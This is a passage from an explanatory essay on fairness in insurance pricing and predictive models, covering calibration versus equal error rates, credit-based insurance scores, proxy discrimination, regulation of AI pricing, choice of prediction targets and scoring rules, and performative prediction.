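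To calibrate prices within a group, an insurer may also have to use the trait it is trying not to discriminate by. Baumann and Loi fitted a standard pricing model to data on 678,013 French car insurance policies, treating the car's age as if it were a protected trait. When the model ignored the car's age, it systematically overcharged owners of cars less than ten years old relative to owners of older ones. Including the car's age removed the bias and slightly improved accuracy, though Baumann and Loi warn that results might differ on other data. If the protected trait were sex, European law would forbid an insurer to correct the bias by charging men and women different prices.

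### The case for calibration over equal rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that forcing error rates to match can harm the people the rule aims to protect. If two groups have different base rates, a court can equalise their false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each. It then either jails some lower-risk people in one group or releases some higher-risk people in the other. The victims of any additional crimes may well live in the same neighbourhoods as the people released. Dolman and Semenovich similarly worry that a bank that approves equal shares of every group may make loans that leave some borrowers in default.

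Corbett-Davies and Goel also point to a statistical problem called infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of a cut-off, including people far from it, so it depends on both how risk is spread within a group and how the court treats borderline cases.

In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden made the point with an example that doesn't involve race or crime. People in two rooms hold coins, each labeled with its chance of landing heads, and a predictor reads only the labels. Suppose Room A has 50 people with 80% coins and 50 with 20% coins, while Room B has 10 people with 80% coins and 90 with 20% coins. The predictor forecasts heads for the 80% coins.

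| Expected results | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of heads that prove correct | 80% | 80% |
| Tails wrongly forecast as heads | 20% | 3% |
| Heads wrongly forecast as tails | 20% | 69% |

The error rates differ enormously, yet the predictor doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly, because its predictions depend only on each coin's exact chance and not on the rooms. Hedden concludes that fairness can't require equal error rates, and he rejects most other statistical measures for similar reasons. Baumann and Loi quote him admitting that he has no positive argument for calibration within groups, which is "just the only one left standing".

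Hedden's example is persuasive against the view that unequal error rates are always unfair. It is less helpful for choosing a real predictor, because nobody has a label showing their true chance of arrest or of a car accident. Also, past mistreatment did not determine which coin each person in the example got.

Baumann and Loi offer the positive argument that Hedden lacks, but only for private insurance. They defend a standard called sufficiency, which requires people who pay the same premium to have the same expected claims, whichever group they belong to. It is slightly weaker than calibration within groups because the premium need not equal the expected claims. Suppose men and women both pay $800, but men can expect twice as much back in claims. They compare this insurer to a baker who sells men twice as much bread for the same money.

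They reject independence because it conflicts with treating like cases alike. Suppose one group has two low-risk members and one high-risk member, and another has one low-risk member and two high-risk members. If everyone at low risk pays L and everyone at high risk pays H, the groups pay the same on average only if

2L + H = L + 2H, so L = H

Equal averages therefore require either a single price for everyone or different prices for people with the same risk. Baumann and Loi think an insurer in a competitive market can't keep a single price unless the state compels low-risk customers to buy. They also reject separation, because the purpose of insurance is to stop people's costs from depending on whether they happen to have an accident.

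This is a strong case against adjusting risk-based prices until the groups match, but it doesn't show that risk-based prices are fair. Baumann and Loi assume that private insurance requires only chance solidarity, and they accept that there may be moral reasons for risk solidarity in areas such as health insurance. Someone who thinks men and women should share the cost of their different risks would reject the comparison with the baker. The European directive on equal treatment and the court ruling that enforced it support that view.

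### Injustice behind the figures

The remaining objection is about why the groups differ, and it applies even if a prediction is accurate and calibrated. Deborah Hellman, whose account of demeaning treatment Pantin found hard to answer, has also argued that people have a duty not to compound injustice. In her view, if someone has suffered a wrong, others have a reason not to treat that person worse because of its effects.

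In one of her examples, some American insurers once refused to cover women whose partners beat them, because these women faced a higher risk of injury and death. The insurers may have predicted the risk correctly, but refusing coverage put the victims at a further disadvantage because of what someone else had done to them. The same reasoning supports the law that Julius Chappelle won in Massachusetts, however accurate the insurers' death rates were.

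The argument explains why two equally accurate predictions can differ morally. Charging a battered woman a higher premium compounds an injustice, whereas charging a reckless driver more does not. Hedden's coin example leaves out whether past injustice contributed to a risk. But the argument is hard to apply widely, because injustice affects many risks to some degree and an insurer's records rarely show which customers have suffered it. If the insurer ignores the extra risk, other customers pay for it, and some of them may also have suffered injustice. The duty not to compound injustice is easier to meet when taxpayers or the wrongdoers pay instead.

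In 2021 the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson distinguished this concern from one he called patterned inequality. When disadvantage already follows racial lines, decisions based on accurate predictions will allocate jobs, loans or freedom along the same lines and help keep one group in a lower position. This worry is about the resulting society and doesn't depend on showing that any particular person's risk came from a past wrong. Fröhlich and Williamson cite Eidelson for the view that accurate models need not be fair.

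In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, the score flagged 375 people in one group and 150 in the other. A lottery that flagged the same total number of people would remove the gap by picking about 262 from each group, but only 35% of its flags would be correct, compared with 80% for the score. Few people would want a court to use that lottery. The comparison shows why someone worried about patterned inequality might accept a somewhat less accurate rule, and why defenders of accuracy ask how much less accurate it would be.

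### What equal premiums cost in accuracy

In *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing*, Xin and Huang looked at that question using data on 100,000 French car insurance policies from 2009 and 2010. They treated gender as the protected trait and compared several ways of limiting its influence. They fitted each model both with the regression methods actuaries normally use and with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

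The model that used gender was the most accurate in every scenario and produced the largest gap between men's and women's average premiums. Without gender in the model, women paid more than men on average, even though men were riskier at every age. This happened because the women in the data were younger on average, and young drivers cost more.

To achieve demographic parity, Xin and Huang changed the data before it entered the model. They lowered men's recorded ages and raised women's until the two distributions roughly matched, which made average premiums for men and women almost equal. However, they question whether it is legitimate to adjust a policyholder's age.

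Making predictions more equal between men and women did not always reduce accuracy compared with leaving gender out. Adjusting age, or a combined score that included occupation and type of car, made the predictions more equal and more accurate, whereas adjusting population density made them less accurate. Accuracy probably improved because the altered ages brought back information about gender. Lowering a man's recorded age raised his predicted risk, and men were in fact riskier than women of the same age.

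Xin and Huang also tested the usual warning about adverse selection by comparing an insurer using a parity model with a competitor that ignored gender. They found limited effects, and overall the insurer would tend to lose relatively high-risk customers and gain low-risk ones. This is reassuring for a market in which no company may use gender, but it doesn't show what would happen if a competitor could still charge men and women different prices.

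In 2025 *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* analyzed the best possible decisions under various fairness rules and found cases in which a rule meant to increase fairness leaves some subgroups significantly worse off. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show who gains and who loses under such a rule.

Suppose the insurer of the 1,000 drivers starts from its distance-based prices, then cuts every man's premium by 100 and raises every woman's by 100. Both groups now pay 400 on average. But a woman who drives short distances pays 300 while a man who drives equally far pays 100, though each costs the insurer 200. The change moves 50,000 a year from women to men, yet it raises the average squared error, the measure of accuracy, by less than 0.6%. Ignoring distance and charging everyone 400 would raise it by just over 2%.

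## Credit scores, proxies and the rules for AI pricing, 2003 to 2026

Distance predicts claims because people who drive further have more chances to crash. In the mid-1990s American car insurers began using credit-based insurance scores, whose link to claims is much harder to explain. These scores are calculated from a person's borrowing record, including late payments, debts and recent loan applications. Insurers use them to predict how much a customer will claim, not whether the customer will pay the premium. By 2007 all the major car insurers used them in some way.

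### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In 2003 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to study these scores and determine whether they were proxies for race. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) used data on about 1.4 million car policies from 2000 and 2001. The data came from five companies with a combined 27% of the market, and had already been used in a study that insurers' trade associations paid for. The FTC also checked the scores against a separate database of claims and found a broadly similar pattern.

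The scores predicted claims. The FTC divided customers into ten equal groups by score and found that insurers had paid nearly twice as much for damage to other people's property in the lowest group as in the highest. After the FTC allowed for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. For most types of cover, people with low scores made more claims but not larger ones. Even so, the lowest group made only 12 collision claims a year per hundred cars.

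The scores also differed greatly by race. Half of the Black customers scored in the bottom 23% of the whole population, and half of the Hispanic customers in the bottom 32%. Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income raised those figures only to 27% and 37%. The FTC calculated how adding the score to a pricing model would change each group's average predicted cost.

| Group | Change when the model adds the score | Change without the proxy effect |
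|---|---|---|
| African American | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanic | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic white | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asian | −4.9% | −4.8% |

A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden one. Before accounting for credit scores, the FTC found that insurers paid 43% more in collision claims for Black customers than for otherwise similar white customers. A model that leaves out race may attribute part of that difference to the score. To measure this proxy effect, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model and checked how strongly the score still predicted claims. By this estimate, the proxy effect accounted for about a ninth of the score's effect on Black customers and a sixth of its effect on Hispanic customers. The scores also separated higher from lower risks within each group.

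This is good evidence that the scores were not just a proxy for race. But even without the proxy effect, Black customers' average predicted cost would still be 8.9% higher than if insurers ignored credit. The FTC tried and failed to build a score that predicted equally well with smaller racial gaps, but noted that someone else might succeed.

The FTC also could not say why the scores predicted claims. Careful people might look after both their debts and their cars, or money worries might distract drivers. People with low scores might share cars and so put more miles on each one, or they might spend less on maintenance. The FTC could test only the maintenance theory, which implies that scores should matter much less for new cars. Among owners of the oldest cars, customers in the lowest-scoring group cost insurers 1.81 times as much as those in the highest. The ratio was still 1.68 among owners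 of the newest cars, so maintenance could explain only a small part of the link.

Consumer groups criticised the FTC for endorsing a correlation it could not explain. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and its allies argued that if insurers didn't have to explain the connection between a characteristic and claims, they could price by any characteristic, even hair colour. An insurer could reply that hair colour would first have to predict claims.

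### Why lawmakers wanted an explanation

Most lawmakers and regulators came to accept that credit scores predicted insurance claims, but they kept arguing about using them. Kiviat (2019), in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, studied more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from the debates to find out why. Policymakers kept asking why the scores worked and why some people had low ones.

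Insurers maintained that it didn't matter why credit scores predicted claims, but they also argued that people who are irresponsible with money are irresponsible behind the wheel. Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, suggested a different explanation in 2009, which was that someone on the minimum wage has to claim for a $400 repair that a richer driver would pay for privately. If he was right, the scores partly predict who will file a claim rather than who will crash.

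Both explanations fit the same data, and under actuarial fairness both justify the same premium. The difference mattered to the policymakers, though, because they were generally willing to let insurers charge people more for being irresponsible but not for being poor.

Michael Miller, an actuary who had co-written an industry-funded study of the scores, gave the insurers' best reply at a Florida hearing that year. He said that past accidents don't cause future ones, and that if insurers had to prove the reason for a correlation, "every risk factor would fail that test". This is a strong objection to demanding proof of causation, but Kiviat found that most policymakers wanted only a plausible explanation, so that they could judge whether the people paying more were to blame.

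The laws they wrote reflect this. A model law that 29 states adopted in whole or part lists events for which insurers should make exceptions, including serious illness, divorce, the loss of a job and military deployment overseas. It also requires insurers to count several mortgage inquiries within 30 days as one, since comparing lenders is sensible. These exceptions rest on a judgement about blame, not on evidence that a driver who has lost a job claims less than others with the same score.

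Few states went further and banned the scores, because a ban would take discounts away from people with good credit. In 2006, polls suggested that Oregon voters would approve a ban, but opinion turned against it after insurers spent $5 million campaigning for the scores. A luck egalitarian would have to argue both that unlucky people don't deserve high premiums and that lucky people don't deserve low ones. Kiviat observes that policymakers readily made the first argument, but hardly anyone made the second.

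### How a model rebuilds a forbidden trait

The FTC's scoring model used 15 facts about a person's credit. A machine-learning model may use thousands of facts from many sources, which gives it many more ways to reconstruct a trait it has not been given. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, call this proxy discrimination, which they define as a practice that looks neutral but harms a protected group, and that is useful to the company at least partly because of its link to the protected trait.

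Their example is a life insurer that uses a model to set prices and charges more to members of a certain Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts early death because members are more likely to come from families with these variants. Membership is therefore a proxy for genes in the model. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though most of the people who pay more may be Black, because it would predict early death just as well among people of one race.

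No one has to intend this. Training adjusts a model to make its errors as small as possible. If a forbidden trait helps predict claims, and no permitted fact captures the same information more directly, giving weight to anything correlated with the trait reduces errors. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simple example of a car insurer's model that uses purchases at a men's clothing shop.

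Deleting the trait from the data doesn't help, because the model can use proxies instead, and deleting the obvious proxies helps only a little. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers and employers from using genetic test results, as well as obvious proxies such as family medical history and visits to genetic counsellors. Prince and Schwarcz expect a model without this information to find less obvious proxies, perhaps a combination of location, web browsing and shopping that no human reviewer would recognise as a sign of genetic risk.

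They call the result "virtually inevitable", but only for traits that carry information insurers can't get more directly. Other traits may predict claims because they are linked to something insurers could measure. In the earlier pool of 1,000 drivers, men cost more only because more of them drove long distances, so inferring sex would not improve a model that already includes distance. In such cases, more data can reduce proxy discrimination, though people lose some privacy. For genes, more data makes the problem worse, because nothing else an insurer could record predicts inherited risk as well.

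### Averaging the trait out

*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) explains a proposed remedy that begins by openly using the forbidden trait.

Suppose that men among the same 1,000 drivers now cost 100 more than before, and women 100 less. Costs that were 600 and 200 for both sexes become 700 and 300 for men, and 500 and 100 for women.

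| Drivers | Number | Expected cost | Price if the insurer ignores sex | Price if it averages sex out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, long distances | 375 | 700 | 650 | 600 |
| Women, long distances | 125 | 500 | 650 | 600 |
| Men, short distances | 125 | 300 | 150 | 200 |
| Women, short distances | 375 | 100 | 150 | 200 |

An insurer that ignores sex charges each distance group its average cost. Three-quarters of long-distance drivers are men, so the group's price is 75% × 700 + 25% × 500 = 650. For drivers of the same sex, going from short to long distances adds 400 to the cost but 500 to the price. The price rises by the extra 100 because long-distance drivers are also more likely to be men.

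To remove it, the insurer estimates the cost for men and women separately at each distance. It then averages the two figures using the proportions of men and women among all its customers, not among drivers who cover that distance. Since the pool is half men, the long-distance price becomes 50% × 700 + 50% × 500 = 600. In symbols, where x is the permitted facts, d the forbidden trait and μ(x, d) the expected cost given both:

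Price ignoring the trait = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d given x)

Price averaging it out = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

Only the weights change. The model infers the trait through P(d given x), whereas P(d) is the same for every customer and so involves no such inference.

The method makes prices less accurate. In this example, averaging out sex raises the average squared error by about 0.6% compared with prices that use both facts, while ignoring sex raises it by about 0.4%. Men also still pay more on average, 500 compared with 300 for women, because more men drive long distances. The method therefore won't satisfy people who want independence between prices and sex, or people who want each price to match expected cost.

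It also requires the insurer to know the trait. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that needs to know it for only some customers, and found that the network worked well on artificial data. But no calculation can determine which traits belong in d. Lindholm and colleagues take that list as given by law or social norms.

### Telematics and public opinion

Telematics, which means pricing based on how a person drives, avoids some of these problems. A device in the car records how hard the driver brakes, accelerates and turns, and often when and where the car goes. Hard braking might predict crashes for obvious reasons, and a driver can learn to brake more gently. If the recordings capture what makes some drivers riskier, insurers also have less need to price by credit score or sex. Kiviat reports that insurance regulators have barely questioned telematics, although it collects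 far more intimate data than a credit report contains.

Regulators' questions have been about recordings that don't show bad driving. Some worried that charging more for driving at night would penalise people who work night shifts. Night driving may well be riskier, but these drivers may have no other way of getting to work. A record of journeys also shows where someone lives and works, so a model could use it as a proxy for race or income.

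The public draws similar distinctions. *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat 2021) reports a February 2019 survey of 1,095 people, weighted to represent American adults. Respondents were told that each type of data had been shown statistically to predict insurance claims or missed loan payments, and were asked how fair it would be to use it.

| Type of data | Fair for car insurers to use | Fair for lenders to use |
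|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |
| How hard a person brakes, accelerates and turns | 50% | Not asked |
| Where or when a person drives | About 30% | Not asked |

The figures combine "somewhat fair" and "very fair" responses. About three-quarters of people also thought it fair for car insurers to use accident history, and about as many thought it unfair to use grocery purchases. People rated web browsing and social media among the least fair factors, along with race and sex, although they choose what they browse and post.

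People who called a predictor fair mostly explained that they saw it as logically related to the outcome, and only occasionally mentioned the statistics. Those who called one unfair often said that it grouped together people who had behaved very differently. One wrote about night driving, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

The survey strongly suggests that most Americans don't consider a predictor fair just because it's accurate. But respondents weren't told who would pay more or less as a result, and the Oregon campaign suggests that this information can change people's minds.

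### Rules for insurers' models

Some laws list the facts that insurers may use and forbid the rest. Under the Affordable Care Act, health insurers may set premiums only by family size, area, age and smoking. California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, limits car insurers to driving record, mileage, years of experience and any other factors the state's insurance commissioner approves. Prince and Schwarcz think such lists are among the most effective ways to prevent proxy discrimination, because they leave a model few facts to use. They doubt the lists would suit most other markets. Both laws apply to insurance that people had to buy, so low-risk customers couldn't easily leave.

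More recent rules generally let insurers use complex models but tell them to examine the results.

| Rule | What it restricts | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado insurance law, 2021 | Outside data and models that hurt a protected group more than their link to losses justifies | They can make insurance less available or affordable to those groups |
| Model bulletin of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), 2023 | No new predictor, but it reminds insurers that existing laws on unfair discrimination cover AI | AI may be inaccurate, discriminatory or hard to understand |
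| New York regulator's circular letter, 2024 | Outside data and AI with a disproportionate effect that insurers can't justify, or could reduce by another method | Outside data may reflect past inequality and reinforce it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No particular predictor, but AI that prices life and health insurance must meet rules on data, records and human oversight | Badly designed systems could exclude people or discriminate against them |

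About half the states had adopted the NAIC's bulletin by 2025. That year Colorado, which already had rules on how life insurers must govern their models, extended them to car and health insurers. The EU's requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

Colorado's regulator also drafted a statistical test for life insurers in 2023. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that the test uses the same logic as the FTC's study, which added race to the model to see whether the weight on another variable changed. Insurers seldom have the data to do this. Prince and Schwarcz note that most states forbid them to collect data on characteristics such as race, so a rule meant to prevent discrimination also makes it harder to detect. Insurers can instead infer race from names and addresses, but *How Proxy Race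 Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that these guesses can distort the test. The EU AI Act, by contrast, lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias.

Colorado's law allows for a variable's connection with losses, so the FTC's figures suggest that a credit score might well pass if it raises Black customers' premiums in line with their claims. Under New York's letter, insurers should also check whether another method would serve the same purpose with less harm. The FTC looked for such a method in 2007 and didn't find one. Prince and Schwarcz predicted that any rule of this kind would face this difficulty, because a proxy that improves predictions serves a legitimate business purpose by definition, and a less discriminatory model that predicts equally well may not exist. A test for proxies doesn't settle how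 much accuracy an insurer should have to give up.

European law permits many accurate proxies too. Denuit and colleagues point out that after the Test-Achats ruling ended separate prices for men and women, the European Commission's guidelines still allowed insurers to use "true risk factors" correlated with sex. An insurer may charge more to cover a car with a powerful engine, even if most drivers of such cars are men.

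American federal policy has moved the other way. A neutral-looking rule has a disparate impact if it falls more heavily on a protected group, and under some federal laws this can be illegal even if nobody intended it. Disparate-impact liability has had limited reach in insurance, which states mainly regulate, but it may apply to home insurers under housing law. Insurers' trade associations challenged a 2013 federal housing rule in court, arguing that such liability was incompatible with pricing by risk. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact rules low priority. He argued in the order that this liability pushes organisations to take account of race and undermines reward for merit. The order could not repeal the underlying statutes or state insurance laws.

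A further order, in December 2025, criticized a general Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, passed in 2024, on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results. That could be a problem if a rule made an insurer change its estimate of what a group's claims will cost. It is not a good objection to a rule that limits only prices, because the insurer's estimate can stay as accurate as before.

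## The choices inside an accuracy objective: target, score and effect on the outcome, 2018 to 2026

An insurer can keep its estimates accurate while a regulator limits its prices only if "accurate" has a definite meaning. For a trained model, the word has a definite meaning only after the developers choose an outcome to predict and a way to score errors. If people will act on the predictions, the developers must also decide whether to judge them against outcomes from before or after the model came into use. These decisions are in addition to the choice of classes. Fröhlich and Williamson note that actuaries pick some variables for those classes and ignore others.

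### A health model that predicted cost instead of need

The target variable is the measured quantity that developers train a model to predict. The best-known study of how much this choice matters concerns American hospital programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Many hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

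The model used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the score was roughly calibrated for cost within each group. But it was badly calibrated for health, since at the 97th percentile of scores Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

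Both findings hold because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of doctors and doctors' own biases all contribute. Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved the problem, because even a perfect forecast would generally have ranked a Black patient below an equally sick white one.

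The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the target.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

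The cost model was best at finding costly patients and the illness model was best at finding sick ones, so neither was more accurate at both. But the Black share of the highest-ranked patients was nearly twice as large under the illness model as under the cost model.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace future cost as the prediction target with an index that combined cost and health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the training process or using race.

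A defender of accuracy can correctly say that the original model predicted cost well and that the hospital chose the wrong target. This defence preserves the claim that the prediction was neutral, but it concedes that the choice of target was not. No measure of predictive error would have revealed the mistake. The choice of cost was not careless, since one aim of these programmes is to save money, and a Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten leading models also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

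Counting illnesses also has problems, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. Extra nursing does not always help the sickest patients most, although hospitals assume it does, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out.

Cost is the right target for an insurer setting a pure premium, because the insurer will have to pay the bills. The choice of target is harder for payments to health plans. Risk adjustment pays plans more for members who are likely to cost more, so a formula that relies on past spending will pay plans too little for groups that received too little care.

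In 2019 the health economist Savannah Bergquist and three co-authors proposed fixing this by changing the data. Policymakers would replace the recorded spending on underserved groups with the spending they wanted to see, then fit the formula to those figures. The formula's target would then openly be a policy goal rather than past spending.

In *Fair regression for health care spending* (2020), Anna Zink and Sherri Rose kept actual spending as the target but changed how errors were weighted in fitting the formula, to stop it from systematically underpaying for groups such as people with mental illness. In their tests, a measure of fairness to the underpaid group improved by as much as 98%, while the formula's overall fit fell by about 4%. The trade may be worthwhile, because a plan that loses money on a group has a reason to design benefits that deter people in that group.

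### Two scores that disagree about which model is better

Once developers have a target, they need a measure of error. It should at least not reward forecasters for reporting a probability they don't believe, but some natural measures do. Suppose a forecaster thinks a driver has a 14% chance of making a claim, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a claim counts as 1 and no claim as 0. The honest forecast of 14% has an expected penalty of 0.24, while a forecast of 0% has an expected penalty of only 0.14. If the penalty is the square of the difference, the honest forecast has the lower expected penalty, 0.12 against 0.14.

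Squared error is therefore a proper scoring rule, a measure of error on which forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. Another is log loss, which developers commonly use to train neural networks. Its penalty is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. After a forecast of 14%, the penalty is 1.97 if the driver makes a claim and 0.15 if not. After a forecast of 0%, the penalty for a claim is infinite.

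If p is the true probability and q is the forecast, the forecaster can expect to do worse than someone who forecasts p by

Squared error: (q − p)²

Log loss: p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Both expressions are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so predicting the true probability gets the best expected score on either measure. But the two measures can rank imperfect models differently. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of a delivery company's vans and warehouses. Each van has a 50% chance of being scratched during the year, and each warehouse has a 1% chance of a fire. The last two rows of the table add up the expected excess for one van and one warehouse.

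| | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched van | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Warehouse fire | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Excess squared error | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.00008 |
| Excess log loss | 0 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

Model B is about thirty times better on squared error because its fire forecast is off by less than one percentage point, but model A is nearly three times better on log loss because model B's fire forecast is a tenth of the true figure.

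Which model the insurer should prefer depends on how much each event costs. If each event costs 1,000, model A underprices a van by 50 and model B underprices a warehouse by 9. If a fire costs 500,000, model B underprices a warehouse by 4,500, which could ruin the insurer.

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish described a general link between scores and decisions. A precaution that costs a fraction t of the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above t. Model A therefore leads to the wrong decision about vans only if t is between 45% and 50%, and model B leads to the wrong decision about warehouses only if t is between 0.1% and 1%.

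Squared error adds up the losses from such mistakes over every value of t, the risk at which a precaution becomes worth taking, and gives each value the same weight. Log loss gives each value a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a precaution that becomes worth taking at a risk of 0.5% counts about fifty times as much as one that becomes worth taking at 47.5%. A developer who picks a score therefore also chooses which decisions matter most, usually without meaning to.

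The choice of score is a smaller problem for neutrality than the choice of target. If one model leads to decisions at least as good as another's at every value of t, it will do at least as well on every proper score. With more data, good models also move closer to the truth, and the disagreement between scores shrinks. It will persist longest for rare and expensive events, where data are scarce and people most need insurance.

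### Forecasts that change what they predict

The comparison of models A and B assumed that forecasts do not affect a warehouse's chance of burning down. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

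In their notation, D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results when someone uses model θ, and ℓ is the loss, or penalty for error. They judge each model on the data that it would itself bring about:

Performative risk of θ = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the data that result from using it, so retraining it on those data does not change it.

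One of their examples, about a biased coin, can be retold as a story about loans. Suppose that if every applicant paid the same interest rate, half would have a 70% chance of defaulting and the other half a 30% chance. (Real default rates are much lower.) The bank charges more to applicants whose forecast risk of default is above 50% and less to those below. For every 10 percentage points that a forecast is above or below 50%, the actual default rate moves 2 points in the same direction.

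A model trained on the old data forecasts a 70% default rate for the riskier half, but the higher interest rate raises their actual default rate to 74%. The bank retrains the model to forecast 74%, and the default rate rises to 74.8%. Further retraining brings the forecast to 75%, which matches the actual default rate.

| Model | Forecast for the riskier half | Their actual default rate | Average squared error |
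|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The model with the lowest error isn't calibrated. It exaggerates the difference between the two halves, which makes the riskier applicants default more often and the safer ones less often. Outcomes become easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error in the forecasts. So a developer who aims for the smallest error after a model comes into use may end up with one that pushes people towards extremes.

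Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures the upward curvature of the loss around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. In the loan example, each round of retraining closes four-fifths of the remaining gap. If raising the forecast by one percentage point raised the default rate by more than one point, retraining would keep pushing the forecast towards 100%.

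Another of their examples has no stable model. In it, a road always clogs if the forecast chance of a jam is below 50%, and otherwise stays clear because drivers avoid it. Retraining would switch the forecast between 0% and 100% forever, and it would be wrong every time.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that when predictions have weak effects and the loss is well behaved, every stable model is close to an optimal one. Without these conditions, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples where a stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and one where retraining leads to the model with the largest performative risk.

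There can also be more than one stable forecast. Suppose an insurer publishes a forecast of the share of houses in a district that will be seriously damaged next year. If the forecast is 10% or less, owners and lenders keep investing in repairs, and 4% of the houses are seriously damaged. If it is above 10%, they stop investing, and 15% are seriously damaged.

Forecasts of 4% and 15% both come true, so both are calibrated. The insurer's starting point determines which one it reaches by retraining. Starting at 8% leads to 4%, and starting at 12% leads to 15%. The insurer could then forecast 15% every year and point to an excellent record. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that the data resulting from a stable predictor cannot refute its optimality.

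Choosing the forecast with the lower squared error would favour 4%, with an error of 0.038 against 0.128, but only because rare damage is easier to predict than moderately common damage. If a high forecast led to damage in 98% of the houses, its error would be 0.020, and the same rule would favour it despite the damage.

This is a problem even for the claim of a neutral answer, usually the safest of the three neutrality claims. Nobody can say what share of the houses will be damaged until the insurer decides what to publish, but the share that would be damaged if investment continued is still a matter of fact.

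### Accurate medical models that harm patients

Doctors often use forecasts to choose treatments, which then affect whether the forecasts come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with good forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would benefit most.

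The usual check on such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC. For survival, this is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table below gives invented figures for the radiotherapy example and for a more fortunate case, in which doctors start giving a preventive drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack. In each case the two groups are equally large.

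| | Radiotherapy | Preventive drug |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Everyone gets treatment | Nobody gets treatment |
| With the model | Only slow-growing tumours get treatment | Only high-risk patients get treatment |
| Group whose treatment changes | Survival falls from 40% to 20% | Heart attacks fall from 30% to 15% |
| Other group | Survival stays at 60% | Heart attacks stay at 10% |
| AUC | Rises from 0.60 to 0.71 | Falls from 0.66 to 0.56 |

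A hospital that monitored only the AUC might keep the harmful model because it appears to improve, and withdraw the helpful one because it appears to fail.

A calibration check would catch the mistake in the radiotherapy example, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients who now survive only 20% of the time. But it would also flag the model in the preventive drug example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if nobody's treatment changes or the treatment has no effect on the patients whose treatment does change.

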